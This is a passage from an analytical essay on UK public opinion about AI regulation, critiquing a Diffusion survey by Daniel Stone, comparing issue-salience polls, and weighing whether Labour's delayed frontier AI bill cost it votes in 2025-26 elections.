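| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 46% | 83% | 38% | 74% |
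| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 81% | 82% | 10% | 94% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 62% | 44% | 17% | 73% |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 97% | 52% | 3% | 96% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 83% | 31% | 10% | 90% |

According to Stone, these groups predict people's views on policy better than age, education or any other single demographic trait. That is almost bound to be true, because the groups are defined by opinions about AI. Someone who thinks that AI is moving too fast and will mainly enrich the wealthy is likely to want laws on it, whatever their age. The last column is more informative, because it shows that more than two-thirds of even the Market Optimists, who like AI most, wanted strong laws.

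The table also casts doubt on the idea that people worry about AI because they have never tried it. In three groups, more than 80% of people had used it, but concern ranged from 27% to 81%. Stone also argues that many people are scared because they understand AI, citing a "literacy index" described as a measure of demonstrated understanding. The index averages nine answers about how familiar people felt with AI's concepts and risks, so it measures confidence at least as much as knowledge.

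### Government powers or trust in companies

Respondents read six pairs of statements about AI policy and said which in each pair they preferred, and how strongly. One pair was close to Labour's pledge. The first statement was that Britain should trust leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily, so that bureaucracy would not slow innovation. The second was that the government should be able to investigate and audit risky AI systems from major technology firms, and stop them if necessary.

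| Position that Stone calls protective | Prefer it | Prefer it strongly | Prefer the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government powers over risky AI systems | 78% | 44% | 10% |
| Permission and payment for copyrighted training data | 70% | 36% | 17% |
| Less reliance on American technology | 69% | 31% | 15% |
| Tighter limits on children's use of AI | 67% | 31% | 23% |
| No national digital identity system | 51% | 30% | 35% |
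| No sharing of NHS records with private companies | 48% | 27% | 41% |

The 78% is the best single measure of public support for controls on the largest developers. The question named major firms, included a reason to choose the other side and offered an "unsure" option, which 11% chose. ControlAI's polls, which offered no alternative, had found 82% support for compulsory testing by AISI and 87% for proof of safety. If acquiescence bias inflated those figures, it seems to have done so only slightly.

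The two options were still not evenly balanced. It is hard to defend systems described as "risky", and the other option required trust in AI companies, which more respondents viewed unfavourably than favourably. Britain's current reliance on voluntary testing would have been a stronger alternative. The question also did not mention pre-release testing, so a respondent could support a power to halt a dangerous model without wanting every new model to wait for approval.

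*UK AI Compass*, the public summary of the research, reports that 78% want "the AI Security Institute, or similar" to have real powers. But the statement that respondents read gave those powers to "the government" and did not mention the AI Security Institute (AISI). The figure therefore cannot show that people want AISI to hold them, or that its change of name in 2025 made no difference to its support.

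Elsewhere Stone reports that respondents answered the six pairs twice, with questions about AI companies in between. The lead for government powers was 57 points the first time and 62 the second, but 68 in the headline figures, and Stone does not explain the difference. With 12% unsure, a 57-point lead would mean a split of about 72% to 16%, so the majority is large in all three versions. The rise from the first answers to the second is weak evidence that information about the companies changed minds, because no comparison group answered twice without that information.

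A separate question asked respondents to choose between two statements. The more widely quoted figure of 85% is the share who agreed that Britain needs strong laws to force companies to make AI safe and that voluntary guidelines are not enough. Another 10% chose the alternative, which was to trust companies to innovate responsibly without more rules. Neither statement offered the option of having existing regulators enforce existing law better, and many respondents who wanted that probably chose strong laws.

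The figures Stone cites do not form a trend, although Stone describes the 85% as the latest point in a years-long rise. The earlier figures are 62% and 72%, from the surveys by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, and 89%, from the Ada Lovelace Institute's own poll. The first two measured comfort, while the 89% measured support for holding products back. The 85% is also lower than the 89% recorded three months earlier.

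### The split over NHS data

On the NHS question, respondents chose between the health service sharing anonymised data with trusted researchers and companies to develop treatments, and keeping records from private companies because of the risk of misuse. They opposed sharing by 48% to 41%. This result makes the 78% more believable. If respondents had picked whichever statement sounded more cautious, they would have rejected data sharing by a wide margin too. They seem instead to have weighed a benefit they cared about against a danger.

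Stone presents all six results as evidence that the public leans towards regulation. But the "protective" answer on digital identity was that the government should not build a system that gives officials too much power. Someone who distrusts the state could pick that answer and also oppose new powers to inspect AI companies. Suspicion of large organisations is more common to the six questions than a wish for regulation.

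Sharing NHS data also divides Labour's supporters, while AI oversight may not. People who intended to vote Labour favoured sharing by 14 points, but those who had voted Labour in 2024 were evenly split, so voters who had since left the party must have been less keen on sharing than those who stayed. Stone calls the issue a political trap for Labour and suggests arguing about consent and safeguards instead of whether to share at all. This advice is reasonable, but it concerns the handling of patients' records, not the testing of frontier models.

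### Distrust of the government and ignorance of AISI

While 78% of respondents wanted the government to have more power over AI, 80% did not trust it to control the technology. Some 48% did not trust it at all, and only 18% had any trust. At least 58% must therefore have wanted to give more power over AI to a government they did not trust to control it.

Voters can, without contradiction, think that only the state is able to restrain large companies and still expect ministers to do it badly. In the focus groups that Stone held in April 2026, a retired woman named Margaret doubted that ministers could regulate anything by themselves, but wanted them to bring in experts and "give them the power to act for us".

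Some of the 80% may have been judging Labour rather than the state. The question referred to "the UK government", and respondents who disliked Keir Starmer outnumbered those who liked him by 50 percentage points. Stone compares the 80% with the 59% who distrusted the government in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, and concludes that people trust the government even less on AI than in general. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

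Respondents were much warmer towards independent regulators. Stone measured this by subtracting the share with an unfavourable view of a body from the share with a favourable one. Independent regulators scored +26, the highest of any institution, compared with +19 for the police, −24 for AI companies and −33 when the question specified American ones. AISI scored −8, with 19% viewing it favourably, 27% unfavourably and 54% having no opinion.

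Stone reads this as a sign that AISI is almost unknown, which is probably right, although the survey did not ask who had heard of it. Awareness could well be lower than 46%, because people will rate an organisation on its name alone, and the pattern of answers suggests that many did. Market Optimists, who liked AI companies, gave AISI +27, and Alarmed Populists, who loathed them, gave it −33. Pragmatic Sceptics gave independent regulators +44, the highest score of any group, but AISI only −2. They would presumably have liked AISI more if they had known that it looks for dangers in companies' models.

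The comparison is also slightly unfair to AISI, because "independent regulators" is a flattering general term, and real regulators such as Ofcom or Ofwat might have scored lower if named. Still, the scores suggest that a government that wants a popular AI law would do better to give the law's powers to a body independent of ministers than to AISI as it stands, which is part of a government department. The scores also help to explain how voluntary testing could continue without much public complaint, since most people had no view of the institute that does it.

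### Whether AI worry has cost Labour votes

Of all respondents, 33% recalled voting Labour in 2024 and 14% intended to vote Labour now. The public summary misreports this as only one in seven of Labour's 2024 voters intending to vote for it again, and Stone makes the same mistake in one passage. If that were true, about two-thirds of Labour's current supporters would not have voted for it in 2024. Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, the web edition of the study, puts the share of Labour's 2024 voters who would vote for it again at a more plausible 44% or so.

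Among people who had stayed with Labour, 58% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 74% of those who had switched to Reform UK and 79% of those who had switched to the Greens. The figure for the whole sample was 69%, so Labour's remaining supporters were notably less worried than average and the switchers somewhat more worried. The sample included roughly 400 people who had stayed with Labour, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps of 16 and 21 points between them and the switchers.

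Stone reports no analysis that compares stayers and leavers of the same age, sex, education and general trust in government. The method section describes a decision-tree analysis, which finds the traits that best predict an outcome, but the outcome was excitement about AI and not how people voted. Without such controls, several other differences between the two groups could have produced the gap:

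- Women were 10 points more likely than men to be concerned about AI, and Labour's support had fallen by 21 points among women and 12 among men.
- People from ethnic minorities were more likely than White British people to be excited about AI (30% against 17%), and more likely to intend to vote Labour (25% against 16%).
- Labour supporters use AI tools more than other parties' voters do, according to City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*, and Diffusion found that 31% of people who had used AI were excited about it, compared with 11% of those who had not.

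Age may account for part of the gap between voters who stayed with Labour and those who left for Reform, since concern was highest among people over 55. It is a poor explanation for the Greens, whose voters tend to be young. Education does not explain much either, because graduates were less concerned than other people and the most Green-leaning attitude group was also the most middle-class. A more likely common cause is hostility to big business. Some 90% of Green voters chose reining in the power of billionaires over supporting businesses and engineers, compared with 62% of Labour voters. Someone with those views might stop supporting a government that seems too close to technology companies, and might dislike AI for the same reason. AI policy could then be one of several grievances, or merely an example of what they already disliked.

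Cause and effect could also be reversed, with people becoming more worried about AI because they have left Labour. Ministers have promoted AI as a source of growth and better public services. Voters who have stopped trusting ministers over the cost of living may also doubt what they say about AI, while loyal supporters remain inclined to believe it.

On the generous assumption that none of these objections applies, worry about AI would account for roughly a quarter of Labour's losses, or more than a million voters. Out of every 100 people who voted Labour in 2024, about 44 have stayed, and 26 of those are concerned about AI. If the 56 leavers are about as worried as those who went to Reform or the Greens, some 43 of them are concerned. Labour has therefore kept 26 of its 69 concerned voters (38%) and 18 of its 31 unconcerned ones (58%). Had it kept 58% of both groups, it would have about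 14 more of the original 100, which is a quarter of the 56 it lost.

The true effect is probably much smaller. Only a low single-digit percentage of respondents named AI as one of the issues that mattered most. Stone replies that AI affects people through issues they do name, such as prices and jobs, and the focus groups contain good examples, including a jobseeker who suspected that software had rejected her before she finished applying. But a frontier AI bill would not obviously win back someone who left Labour because they could not find work, even if an algorithm had sifted their applications.

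Faulty memories add to the uncertainty. Some people who now say they voted Labour in 2024 may not have done so, because people's memories of their vote tend to shift towards the winner, and the survey would count most of them as lost Labour voters. Others may have switched from Labour to Reform and now believe they voted Reform in 2024, which would hide a real loss. Soon after an election, YouGov often records how its panel members voted, and those records would have been a better basis for the comparison.

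Stone reports no question about whether respondents knew of Labour's pledge on frontier AI or the delay to the bill. Even a proven link between worry about AI and voters leaving Labour would not show that the delay contributed to their decision.

### Distrust as a switch between Reform and the Greens

Stone also has a theory about where worried voters go. People who are anxious about AI but still believe that the state can act move to the Greens, and people who have given up on the state move to Reform. Distrust, in Stone's phrase, "acts as a switch on existing anxiety". The main evidence is a comparison of regions, for which Diffusion gives the figures:

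| Region | Do not trust the government at all to control AI | Rise in Reform's support since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| East Midlands | 64% | 11 points |
| North East | 62% | 14 points |
| Scotland | 51% | 21 points |
| London | 34% | 7 points |

If distrust led people to support Reform, support for the party should have risen more in the East Midlands than in Scotland. It rose about half as much, and less than in seven of the nine other regions and nations for which the study gives figures. The table still labels the East Midlands "High distrust → High Reform". Of the four places compared, only London fits the theory well. Among the other three, support rose less where distrust was higher.

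London also differs from the rest of the country in many ways. It has a large ethnic-minority population, and the survey found that ethnic-minority voters trusted the government more on AI and were much less likely to support Reform. That could explain London's position in the table even if trust did not influence anyone's vote.

These figures cannot disprove the theory either. A sample of 2,774 that matched the population would contain only about 230 people in Scotland and 200 in the East Midlands, so chance might account for much of the difference between the two. Regional averages are also a poor guide to individuals, because the people who move to Reform in a region where distrust is high need not be the distrustful ones.

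The six attitude groups fit the pattern no better, although Stone argues that they confirm it. Stone's main example of people who still trust the state enough to vote Green is the Pragmatic Sceptics, 40% of whom intended to do so. The main example of people who have lost that trust is the Disengaged Traditionalists, 40% of whom intended to vote Reform. Yet in both groups, 10% trusted the government to control AI and 88% distrusted it. The Uncertain Middle were more trusting, at 17%, but leaned towards Reform. Alarmed Populists trusted the government least and split almost evenly, with 28% for the Greens and 25% for Reform.

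Age and class separate the two main groups far more clearly than trust does. Two-thirds of Disengaged Traditionalists were over 55, and fewer than half belonged to the professional and managerial classes. Pragmatic Sceptics were one of the youngest groups, and 72% belonged to those classes. Reform tends to do well among older voters without degrees and the Greens among younger graduates, so AI may not be needed to explain which party each group moved to.

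A narrower version of the theory might still hold, in which the two kinds of leaver differ in whether they think politics can still be repaired, which is different from trusting the present government. Stone cites no survey question on this and relies on the focus groups, where 13 of the 48 participants seemed to believe that institutions could still act on AI, 9 seemed resigned and 26 were mixed. Stone made these judgements alone. There was also no focus group for Disengaged Traditionalists, the group whose resignation is supposed to explain Reform's rise.

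### Whether supporters of regulation are more active

According to Stone, people who want stronger regulation are more politically active and more likely to vote than those who prefer lighter regulation, so ignoring them is the greater risk for politicians. In the year before the survey, 57% of Alarmed Populists and 53% of Pragmatic Sceptics had signed a petition, and about a quarter had contacted their MP. Among Market Optimists, 45% had done nothing political.

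This compares attitude groups, not supporters and opponents of regulation. Most Market Optimists wanted strong laws, so their inactivity is evidence both for and against the claim. So did 73% of the Uncertain Middle, who were the least active of the groups for which Stone gives figures, with 53% having done nothing. Alarmed Populists and Pragmatic Sceptics make up only about 40% of the people who chose strong laws. Another quarter are Disengaged Traditionalists, whose activity Stone does not report.

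The measures also differ. If 45% of Market Optimists did nothing, 55% did something, which might not be far below the figure for the more anxious groups. Stone could have settled this by comparing the 85% who chose strong laws with the 10% who chose to trust companies, since the same people answered both sets of questions.

People with strong views on AI regulation are plausibly more active than those with weak ones, but the survey recorded petitions and letters on any subject, and someone who writes to their MP about sewage will not necessarily write about AI. Signing a petition is also much easier than changing one's vote. The active groups may be scarcer where votes matter most, since only 12% of respondents in marginal seats were Pragmatic Sceptics.

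### Findings and strategic advice

In the study, Stone labels some passages "Strategic Implication" and describes them as "analytical judgements, not findings". The label is useful but doesn't reliably separate the two. The theory that distrust works as a switch appears in unlabelled text as though the data had established it, while the ratings of AISI and independent regulators, which are survey results, appear under the label.

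Claims about voting also get stronger the further they are from the figures. The body of the study says AI anxiety is "not the sole driver" of changes in the vote but is "entangled" with them, and this is the only version that is fair to the evidence. The executive summary says AI anxiety "is reshaping the electoral map". *What Britain Really Thinks About AI*, an invitation to an event about the research, says the event will reveal how public opinion on AI is "already moving votes".

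Much of the strategic advice is based on a test of five recorded messages. As they listened, respondents moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found each message, then rated it again afterwards. A message calling for artists to be paid when companies train AI on their work scored highest in the later ratings, at 75.4. One calling for AISI to have legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems scored 72.7. It described AISI as "the independent regulator", which AISI is not, and so benefited from the appeal of a more popular kind of body.

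A message about long-term dangers did worst while people were listening, though it did better once they had time to think. It warned that AI could design bioweapons or escape human control, which are among the main reasons for regulating frontier models. One focus-group participant called such warnings "scaremongering", and another thought people could simply pull the plug. Yet about half of survey respondents said they were very or extremely concerned about AI being used to create bioweapons. Many people may find the danger alarming when a pollster lists it but remote when someone bases a political argument on it. If so, a minister could win support for the frontier AI bill more easily by presenting it as a check on powerful companies than as protection from catastrophe.

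That is close to what Stone recommends. Naming "US tech billionaires" is supposed to unite Green and Reform voters, since 55% of Reform's supporters also preferred reining in billionaires to supporting business. But the question was heavily loaded. One version described billionaires and wealthy corporations using AI to get richer at the expense of millions of people's jobs and wages. A respondent could object to that without wanting any particular rule about AI.

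The survey included one randomised experiment. It asked a random third of respondents how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI, another third how important it was to do so rather than rely on American technology, and the rest how important it was to do so before China did. The shares answering "very" or "extremely" important were 53%, 63% and 55%, respectively. Stone later prints what appear to be the same results as answers about creating strong laws to regulate AI. The figures for Alarmed Populists, for example, are identical. One of the labels must be wrong, and the earlier one fits the results better, because under the later one the Market Optimists would be among the strongest supporters of regulation. The experiment therefore gives no reliable evidence that mentioning America makes people want AI laws.

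Stone advises politicians to treat AI governance as a "proxy for competence", because failing to act on it signals the same passivity that voters are punishing elsewhere. Voters would see passivity only if they noticed the failure to act. Stone reports how persuasive people found each message, but not whether hearing one made them more likely to vote for a party that promised to regulate AI.

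## Where AI ranks among the issues voters care about

The delay has done little political damage, and the simplest explanation is that people want an AI law but choose their party for other reasons. In Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026), 3% of 995 British adults mentioned AI or technology as an important issue facing the country, and about one in 200 put it first. These figures fit that explanation well, but they depend a good deal on how the pollster asks the question.

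### Three ways of asking

Pollsters usually estimate an issue's salience by asking people what the important issues are, and three long-running British series do this in different ways. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives people a list and lets them choose as many issues as they like. YouGov also gives a list but allows at most three choices. Ipsos interviewers ask for the most important issue and then for any others without offering a list, and Ipsos sorts the replies into categories.

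The results below come from ONS (2026), with 3,510 respondents in June; YouGov (2026), with 1,757 adults in late May; and the August Ipsos survey.

| Issue | ONS: any number from a list | YouGov: up to three from a list | Ipsos: in their own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living or prices | 88% | Not offered | 21% |
| NHS or health | 78% | 29% | 20% |
| Economy | 70% | 54% | 32% |
| Crime | 61% | 18% | 11% |
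| Immigration | 59% | 45% | 42% |
| Employment or unemployment | 54% | Not offered | 11% |
| Housing | 52% | 17% | 13% |
| AI | No figure in the bulletin | Not offered | 3% |

The gaps have little to do with when the surveys were done. Ipsos' *Issues Index June 2026* (2026) is from the same month as the ONS survey, but 19% mentioned the NHS to Ipsos, while 78% ticked it for the ONS. Immigration also ranks first when people answer in their own words, but fifth when they can tick everything that applies.

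The ONS lets people choose as many issues as they like from a list. The percentages for the eight issues with figures in its June bulletin add up to 515%, so the average person chose at least five of them. The ONS therefore measures something like agreement that an issue is important, which hardly anyone would deny about the NHS. YouGov's respondents chose 2.75 issues on average and had to leave out most of the list. Ipsos's respondents named about as many (2.8), but without prompting.

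A list also reminds people of things they would not have thought of. In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked some Americans an open question about the country's most important problem, and only about 2% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. When they gave other respondents a list of those four problems, 60% chose one, although they could name a different problem if they preferred.

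Open questions have their own bias towards issues that are in the news and have short names. They also require the pollster to decide how to categorise each answer. If someone told Ipsos that robots were taking people's jobs, Ipsos might count the answer under unemployment, AI or both.

The open question is probably the best of the three for predicting votes, because people are unlikely to leave a party over an issue they cannot call to mind. But an election campaign reminds people of issues, so a subject that few people name in August could matter more after weeks of speeches about it.

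*On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005), by the political scientist Christopher Wlezien, argued that such questions also mix up how important an issue is with how much of a problem it currently is. People may stop naming the economy in good times without caring any less about it. This matters for AI because the dangers a frontier AI bill would address have mostly not happened yet. In August, 1% of Ipsos' respondents mentioned nuclear weapons or nuclear war, but it would be wrong to infer that the other 99% were unconcerned about them.

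### AI's place from 2023 to 2026

The ONS has asked about important issues since October 2022, and the top three have not changed. The figures here come from ONS (2024), ONS (2025), the June 2026 survey and the latest survey, ONS (2026), which ran from 7 October to 1 November.

| Issue | August 2024 | August 2025 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 86% | 87% | 88% | 90% |
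| NHS | 81% | 82% | 78% | 79% |
| Economy | 66% | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Immigration | 60% | 65% | 59% | 59% |
| Crime | 65% | 60% | 61% | 56% |

None of these bulletins gives the share of people who chose AI as an important issue. They report only the more common answers, so they do not show whether AI was on the list. The ONS asks separately about AI's benefits, its risks and how much people trust it.

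If AI was not on a survey's list of issues, the results cannot show how much people care about it. The ONS had the same problem with strikes until it added industrial action to its list in December 2022, when 44% of people chose it straight away. Anyone who had seen only the previous two months of results could have concluded that nobody minded the strikes. By October 2026 the share choosing industrial action had fallen to 10%.

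YouGov's tracker did not include AI in May 2026. The list had 14 issues, from the economy to transport, and the only other answers were "none of these" (1%) and "don't know" (3%). In the same survey, YouGov asked how well the government was handling 15 subjects, none of which was AI. YouGov's *The most important issues facing the country 2011-2026* uses the same question throughout, and YouGov (2023) asked it of 1,778 adults in September 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. A tracker needs a stable list to keep its results comparable, which makes it slow to register a new issue.

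The choice of list matters for established issues too. The tracker's list in May included the economy and tax but not the cost of living. In January, YouGov (2026) included the cost of living in a survey for iNHouse, a communications agency, and 54% chose it.

YouGov's list of issues does not include AI, but comparing it with the Ipsos series gives a rough idea of how AI might have done. In August, 2% of people told Ipsos that Brexit or Europe was an important issue, slightly fewer than mentioned AI. On YouGov's list in May, 14% chose "Britain leaving the EU". If being listed raised AI's share as much, AI would overtake tax, housing and crime. Other issues gained much less. Education, for example, had 9% with Ipsos and 10% with YouGov. AI might have gained as much as Brexit or as little as education, and YouGov would have to add it to the list to find out.

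Of the three series, only Ipsos has a usable figure for AI. Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,004 adults, found that 2% mentioned AI or technology, which ranked about 25th. By August, 3% mentioned it and it ranked about 20th. The margin of error on each figure is roughly one point, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Evidence from before 2026 is thinner. Ipsos' *Immigration remains the biggest issue facing Britain* (2025) reports that the top five issues in October 2025 were immigration, the economy, the NHS, inflation and lack of faith in politicians, so AI was not among the leading issues then. It was not among them in November 2026 either, when immigration and inflation tied on 37%, according to Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026).

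The 3% who named AI in August were only 26 people, too few to describe reliably. People in the highest social grade (5%) and those aged 35 to 54 (4%) named it slightly more often. The category also includes technology in general, so some of the 26 may have meant something other than AI. Diffusion's much larger survey also put AI in the low single digits, so the Ipsos result is unlikely to be due to an unusual sample.

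Pollsters sometimes ask about threats instead of issues. On 14 October 2026, YouGov's *From the following list, which do you consider to be the biggest* (2026) asked people to pick the biggest threat to the UK from a list. AI could rank higher on a question like this, because people can see something as a grave danger without having a current complaint about it. For the same reason, the answers are a poor guide to how people vote. Someone might choose AI and still decide between the parties on mortgage rates. Allowing only one answer also means that the poll does not count people who see AI as the second-biggest threat.

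### How few votes might move

An illustrative calculation shows how a very popular policy can have almost no effect on an election. Take 1,000 voters, of whom 850 want a law on AI. Suppose that 3% of the 850 put AI ahead of every other issue, that a third of those know Labour promised a law and has not introduced it, and that a quarter of those who know would change their vote because of it. The number of votes that move is then

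850 × 0.03 × 1/3 × 1/4 ≈ 2.1.

If 15% put AI first and everything else stays the same, about eleven votes move.

| Share of the 850 who put AI first | Number of people | Those who know of the pledge | Votes that move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 3% | 25.5 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| 15% | 127.5 | 42.5 | 10.6 |

Only some of these inputs come from surveys. The 850 matches the 85% in Diffusion's survey who chose strong laws on AI. The 3% is the share of all adults who mentioned AI at all to Ipsos in August. Only 0.5% put it first, so the top row is closer to what Ipsos measured and the second row is a high estimate. Supporters of a law may be somewhat more likely than others to put AI first, but they make up so much of the population that their figure cannot be much higher than the overall one.

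The 15%, the third and the quarter are all hypothetical, and the quarter is a pure guess. A third would be remarkably high among the general public for such a little-noticed pledge, but it is more plausible among the few people who care about AI more than any other issue.

Two votes in every thousand would be about 60,000 of the roughly 29 million cast in 2024, or fewer than 100 in an average constituency. Labour's loss would be smaller, because it can lose only people who would otherwise have voted for it. If they made up a third of those 60,000, Labour would lose about 20,000 votes. The delay would move one vote in every hundred only if about 14% of the law's supporters put AI first, which is close to the 16% of adults who put the economy first in August.

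The calculation leaves out people who rank AI third or fourth but are otherwise undecided between two parties, and a minor issue could decide their vote. It also multiplies its inputs, so it is sensitive to errors in any of them. If everyone who put AI first knew of the pledge, the middle row would rise from two votes to six. Only large errors in several inputs at once would turn that into a loss a government would notice.

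### Popular policies that stay quiet

Governments can ignore a majority on an issue few people follow. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with the law on 39 policies across the American states. The law matched what most people in the state wanted only about half the time, and more often on issues that attracted more attention. Britain has a single national parliament and a stronger party whip, so the exact proportion does not apply there, but the finding suggests that it is fairly normal for a majority not to get the policy it wants.

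Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains who tends to win when most voters ignore an issue. It examines the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, which affect jobs and a great deal of money but get no attention from most voters. Culpepper argued that managers usually got the rules they wanted as a result, more because they lobbied well and politicians deferred to their expertise than because of campaign donations. He called this "quiet politics", in which technical committees and informal agreements shape the rules. Business loses much of this advantage once the public starts to watch, because politicians then have more to gain from pleasing voters than from pleasing managers.

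Frontier AI has most of the features that Culpepper described. The subject is technical, a handful of companies know more about their models than any legislator does, and AISI tests those models with the companies' agreement. A law would impose noticeable costs on the companies, while its benefits would be spread across people who mostly have no opinion of AISI. On this theory, a government could postpone the law for years with little objection from voters, however many of them supported it in polls.

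The theory fits the outcome better than it fits the known reasons for it. Computing attributed the early delays to fear of the American administration, which is different from deference to managers' expertise. The companies' wishes may still have mattered a lot, since the administration was defending a largely American industry. But a long delay on an issue that gets little public attention would also be expected if ministers were simply busy, so the delay is not evidence that the companies' lobbying caused it.

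Copyright, by comparison, became a prominent AI issue. Famous musicians campaigned against letting companies train models on their work without permission, and the House of Lords repeatedly defeated the government over the issue in 2025. Around the same time, Peter Kyle added copyright to the planned AI bill. Probably not many more people cared about copyright than about frontier models, but those who did were organised, well known and certain of what they stood to lose.

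R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), however, points out that politicians also worry about opinions that voters do not yet hold strongly but could come to hold if something went wrong and an opponent told them who was to blame. A score of 3% would not reassure a minister who thinks this way, because salience can change fast. Ipsos found that the share of people naming inflation rose by seven points between October and November 2026, and from 28% to 44% among Labour supporters. A serious accident involving a frontier model could do the same for AI, and there would already be a majority in favour of a law. It is therefore partly luck that politicians have suffered little political damage over the issue so far.

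### Worry about AI inside other issues

Daniel Stone of Diffusion argues that AI affects people through issues they do name, such as jobs, prices and public services. If he is right, the rankings leave out much of the worry about AI.

The case that concern about AI is part of concern about other issues is strongest for jobs. The share of people who told the ONS that employment was an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 41% a year later and 54% in June 2026. In the June 2026 survey, nearly half of adults under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk, and about a third thought it could reduce their income. Some of that fear probably influenced the answers about employment.

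Other details in the ONS data suggest that AI is not the main cause of the rise. Unemployment rose between mid-2024 and late 2025, which would have made people worry about jobs anyway. ONS notes that the employment figure has been fairly stable since November 2025. Worry about AI, however, kept growing during 2026. In October, 55% of women and 46% of men chose employment, but in June men and women had been equally likely to expect each kind of harm from AI. Among people aged 70 and over, 45% chose employment although only 4% thought AI could threaten their own job, but they may have been thinking of their grandchildren.

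The argument that fear of AI is hidden inside other concerns is much weaker for the NHS and prices. When ONS asked in June how AI might improve people's lives, 20% of people, and 26% of over-70s, said it could improve their access to healthcare. Some people who worry about the NHS evidently see AI as part of the answer. The share choosing the NHS also fell by nine points between June 2024 and June 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a growing fear of AI behind that choice. The cost of living was already the most common answer in October 2022, at 93%, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

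Crime may be a better candidate than either, though Stone gives it little attention. In June, 63% of adults thought AI could make them more likely to experience cybercrime, and 61% called crime an important issue. But the ONS bulletins do not show how many people gave both answers, and the share calling crime important has been falling.

The Ipsos figures limit how much the hidden worry about AI could matter. In August, 0.5% of adults put AI first and 2.1% put unemployment first. If everyone who chose unemployment had meant AI, the total would be 2.6%, a little below the generous assumption in the calculation above. Some hidden worry is likely, but reaching the 15% that moves eleven votes would require everyone who put unemployment or inflation first to have meant AI, along with about a quarter of those who put the NHS first, which seems very unlikely.

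A pollster could directly measure how often AI is behind concerns about jobs or prices by asking people who name those issues what exactly worries them, without mentioning AI, and counting how many bring it up. The question would also show whether they want retraining, higher benefits or limits on automation, none of which Labour's frontier AI pledge offered.

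## Parties, elections and an unkept promise

Between May 2025 and July 2026 Labour lost two supposedly safe parliamentary seats, many council seats and a prime minister. AI was not among the main reasons that voters or MPs gave for any of these losses. The delay to the frontier AI bill therefore probably contributed very little, although pollsters may not always have offered AI as an answer.

### Voters' reasons in 2025 and 2026

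Reform UK made large gains in the English local elections of 1 May 2025. On the same day it won the Runcorn and Helsby by-election, taking a seat that Labour had won less than a year earlier by almost 15,000 votes. In *The elections show Starmer is handing Britain over to Reform UK*, Gill (2025) cites a Labour source who told the BBC that voters on every doorstep were angry about cuts to winter fuel payments and benefits. One woman complained that the party had "gone back on everything" it had promised the working class. More in Common (2025), a research agency, reported that the public was losing faith in Labour's ability to deliver change and wanted ministers to reverse the winter fuel cut. Because ministers were still planning an AI bill then, few people could have felt that the government had broken its word on the bill.

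Panel data, from surveys that question the same people repeatedly, support the economic explanation. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Economic security as Labour's electoral foundation* found that Labour's losses between 2024 and 2025 were especially heavy among voters who felt economically insecure, whether they leaned left or right, and that immigration also mattered. The foundation works to reduce poverty and set up the panel to study economic security, so it was more likely to find an economic cause than a technological one. Some of the insecurity may have come from fear of losing work to AI, but a bill on testing frontier models would have done little about that.

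On 26 February 2026 Labour lost Gorton and Denton, in Greater Manchester, to the Greens, who won 14,980 votes to Reform's 10,578 and Labour's 9,364 (UK Parliament, *By-election for the constituency of Gorton and Denton on 26 February 2026*, 2026). Labour's share of the vote fell from about 51% to 25%. Liz Kendall had set aside a general AI bill the previous December, which gave people who followed the subject closely a reason to be annoyed.

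The next day More in Common held focus groups with Green, Labour and Reform voters. *Gorton and Denton* (Hodgson and Tryl, 2026) identifies the cost of living as the main cause of disillusionment with Labour. The Green voters had all voted Labour before. Explaining why they had given up on the party, they talked about rent, food prices and U-turns, and several regretted Labour's decision to stop Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, from standing. None of those quoted on their dissatisfaction with Labour mentioned AI. The group was small, but its members could raise any subject, so their answers were not limited to a pollster's list.

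The size of the defeat also makes it very unlikely that Labour lost the seat because of the delay. Labour finished 5,616 votes behind the Greens, so it needed to win over at least 2,809 of their voters, or 19%, to overtake them. A different candidate might have managed it. In a Survation poll reported in New Statesman (2026), nearly three in ten Green voters said they would have voted for Burnham. Such answers probably overstate support for a popular politician who did not have to campaign, but there is no sign that a law on frontier AI could have changed anything like as many votes.

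Labour did badly again in the local elections of 7 May 2026. YouGov (2026) asked people who had voted which of 23 issues had most influenced their choice. The economy and cost of living came first (27%), followed by immigration (26%), crime (21%), the state of the roads (20%), and racism or the far right (19%). YouGov's article does not list all 23 issues, so AI may not have been among them. Local councils also have no power over frontier AI, although many people used these elections to protest against the national government.

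If the delay drove anyone away, they were most likely former Labour voters who went to the Greens, a group that Diffusion had found to be unusually worried about AI. According to YouGov's *Labour lost almost four times as many voters to the Greens* (2026), 46% of Labour's 2024 voters who took part in the May elections stayed with the party, 22% chose the Greens and 6% chose Reform. But when Green voters gave their reasons, 46% named racism or the far right and 33% named the environment. Those figures cover all Green voters, including people who had never supported Labour, and a small number with other motives might not show up in them.

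Later analysis from inside the party supported this. Mainstream (2026), a Labour group that Burnham had backed, reported that two-thirds of people who had left Labour thought the government had weakened the economy. It also listed winter fuel, disability benefits and tax as unpopular decisions. Burnham's supporters had an interest in blaming Keir Starmer's economic record, but no obvious reason to leave out AI if voters had complained about it.

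### The change of leader

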